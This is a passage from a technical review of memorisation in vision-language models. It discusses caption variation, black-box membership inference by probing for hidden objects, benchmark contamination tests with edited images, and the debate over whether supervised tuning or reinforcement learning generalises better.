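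The gain in accuracy from five captions also looks unreliable. It appeared when the researchers used each caption in exactly 20 of the 100 epochs. When they chose a caption at random each time, accuracy was 62.4 per cent, slightly below the 63.1 per cent with a single caption. But random choice also gives each caption about 20 epochs, usually between about 16 and 24. Such a small difference in balance seems unlikely to matter, so variation between training runs may account for much of the gain.

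Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Hiding words removes information, whereas a second caption adds some, so one would expect them to affect accuracy differently. The effect also varies by benchmark: in Jayaraman and colleagues' study, hiding words lowered accuracy on ImageNet but improved results on tests of how words in a caption relate to each other. Stronger weight decay, however, reduced memorisation and raised ImageNet accuracy in the same study. The evidence that varied text weakens memorisation is therefore better than the evidence about how it affects accuracy, and neither study measured the effect on a model that generates text.

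### Questions that general knowledge can't answer

An auditor who sees only a model's replies can't subtract one set of probabilities from another. In *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead tried asking questions that a model could answer only if it had been trained on the image.

One test uses software to find the objects in a photograph and cover one with a black patch. GPT-4o supplies other objects that would fit the scene, and the model under test has to pick the hidden object from a list that includes them. If the patch is on a table, the choices might be a cup, a plate and a bowl. In a second type of question, the photograph is in greyscale, and the model has to choose the original colour of a marked object. The prompt tells the model that it has seen the image in training.

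Some of these questions are too easy. If one option is a camel and another is a fish, the desert around the patch reveals the answer. To filter out such cases, Yin and colleagues use a language model to judge, from a description of the scene, whether each wrong option would be plausible there. They keep the questions with the most plausible wrong options, favouring prominent objects in the image. They ask each question four times and use the share of correct answers as the membership score.

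This approach tests for recall of image content but not of wording. It also controls only for knowledge that a text model can apply to a written description. A good vision-language model might infer from a shadow, a reflection or the visible edge of a handle that the hidden object is a cup, without remembering the photograph. Asking the same questions of a model that never trained on the images would show how many it could answer from the visible parts alone.

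On VL-MIA, where the two groups of images also differ in ways other than membership in the training data, the AUC was between 0.54 and 0.60 for three open models. A simplified version, without the filter and with a smaller model writing the questions, scored at most 0.05 lower. With about 300 images in each group, differences of that size are mostly within chance variation, so they are weak evidence that the filter helps.

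Yin and colleagues also built a fairer set from COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with labelled regions. They tested DAM, a model that describes marked parts of an image, on 200 images it had trained on and 200 that it hadn't. The AUC was 0.584, almost three standard errors above 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The groups may still differ. In the same comparison, Min-K% reached 0.743 using only the probabilities of the request, while no score on the matched COCO split described earlier exceeded 0.57. DAM may memorise more because it trains on detailed descriptions of regions. But if its developers chose training images with particularly clear regions, those images would be easier for any model to predict. Yin and colleagues report no blind classifier, which would have been a quick check.

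DAM answered best about regions that were labelled in its training data, less well about other regions of the training images, and worst about unseen images. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but labelled regions may also be larger or more distinct, so the best control would be equally prominent regions in unseen images.

The results for commercial models are much weaker. Yin and colleagues treated 100 Flickr photographs from before July 2024 as members and 100 later ones as non-members, and got AUCs of 0.561 to 0.572 for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3. With so few images, these are less than two standard errors above guessing. The paper lists knowledge cut-off dates of October 2023 for GPT-4o-mini and August 2023 for Claude 3, so any "member" uploaded between those dates and July 2024 couldn't have been in the training data. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the older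 photographs were in it.

### Recognising a question without reading the picture

Altered benchmarks change the answer in the picture instead of hiding it. Besides the street scenes described in the last section, Park and colleagues edited images from MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions that require both the picture and the text. Nearly 500 of the questions had a usable edited version. The table gives accuracy before training and after three epochs on the benchmark.

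| Model and training questions | Original images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, before | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, original wording | 50.7% | 37.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, reworded questions | 62.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, before | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, original wording | 99.0% | 56.0% |

Before training, both models did better on the edited images, which often show the important detail more clearly. After training on the original questions, LLaVA gained 13 points on the original images and lost 32 on the edited ones. If it had become better at this kind of question, it should have improved on both. Memorisation here means a stored link from a scene and question to an answer, strong enough to override what the edited image shows.

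Comparing the two changes comes close to the subtraction with trained and left-out items, but Park and colleagues trained on the whole benchmark, so they had no control set of edited questions whose originals were left out of training. If training had also made LLaVA worse at reading generated images in general, that would account for part of the 32 points. Keeping half of the benchmark out of training would separate that effect from memorisation.

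The amount of damage depended on the training text. When LLaVA trained on reworded questions, it did better on the original images and lost only 11 points on the edited ones. With LoRA, rewording made much less difference to the edited images. The larger model also had a wider gap between original and edited images. With standard tuning on the street scenes, the gap was about 19 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and 38 for the 13-billion-parameter one.

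Park and colleagues flag a model whenever it does worse on the edited images than on the originals. The rule needs no uncontaminated model for comparison, but it is stricter on some datasets than others. An uncontaminated LLaVA scores 31.5 points higher on the edited MMStar images than on the originals, but only 4.3 points higher on the edited street scenes, so memorisation has to shift the gap much further on MMStar before the rule flags the model.

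Comparison with a clean model also helps interpret the one-epoch test from the last section, which mixed the street scenes into LLaVA's instruction data. The resulting model had almost the same accuracy on the original images as the model trained without them, but scored 6.4 points lower on the edited images, a gap near the limit of what chance could produce. Even if the gap is not due to chance, it would be odd evidence of memorisation, because memorised answers would have to mislead the model on the edited images without helping it on the originals.

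An older test changes the answer options instead of the image, replacing the wrong choices with answers to unrelated questions. This makes the benchmark much easier. On MMStar, the change raised LLaVA's accuracy by 34 points before any training on the benchmark, but by only 12 after three epochs of standard tuning on it. Park and colleagues still count this as a failure to detect the training, because the test flags a model only if its accuracy falls. Qwen2-VL's accuracy did fall, from 99.0 to 97.8 per cent, but this means little because a model that already gets 99 per cent right has almost no room to improve.

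### Does supervised tuning memorise and reinforcement learning generalise?

Some researchers use "memorise" to mean failing to adapt to new rules, rather than storing particular items. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised tuning, this report's main focus, with reinforcement learning on two tasks. One was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24, and the other was a navigation task in which it had to follow directions through city streets.

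The test conditions then differed from those in training. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For a purely visual change, the model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed conditions, while further supervised tuning made it worse. The model still needed some supervised tuning to produce answers in the required format before reinforcement learning could work.

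In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) dispute the general conclusion. Using the card game and a box-pushing puzzle, they found that much of the failure came from training with one fixed set of instructions. If a king is worth 10 in every training example, the model can ignore the sentence that gives the king's value and still lower its loss. When they varied the instructions, supervised tuning generalised well to rules that weren't in the training data. Training on worked reasoning also helped with harder versions of the tasks.

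This explains the results with changed rules better than those with changed suits, because Lin and colleagues varied the instructions but not the pictures. The experiment with invented people suggests that varying the pictures helps too, since using a new picture in each epoch prevented the late fall in accuracy on held-out pictures. The original contrast is therefore partly due to the data, and it doesn't establish that supervised tuning always leads to memorisation.

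Neither side's evidence shows whether a model stored individual examples. A model could treat every king as 10 without having stored any particular hand, and a model that adapts perfectly to new rules could still give a training answer a higher probability than it would without training on that example. A test for this would compare hands from the training set with new hands under the same rules, and score the wording of the solutions as well as whether they reach 24.
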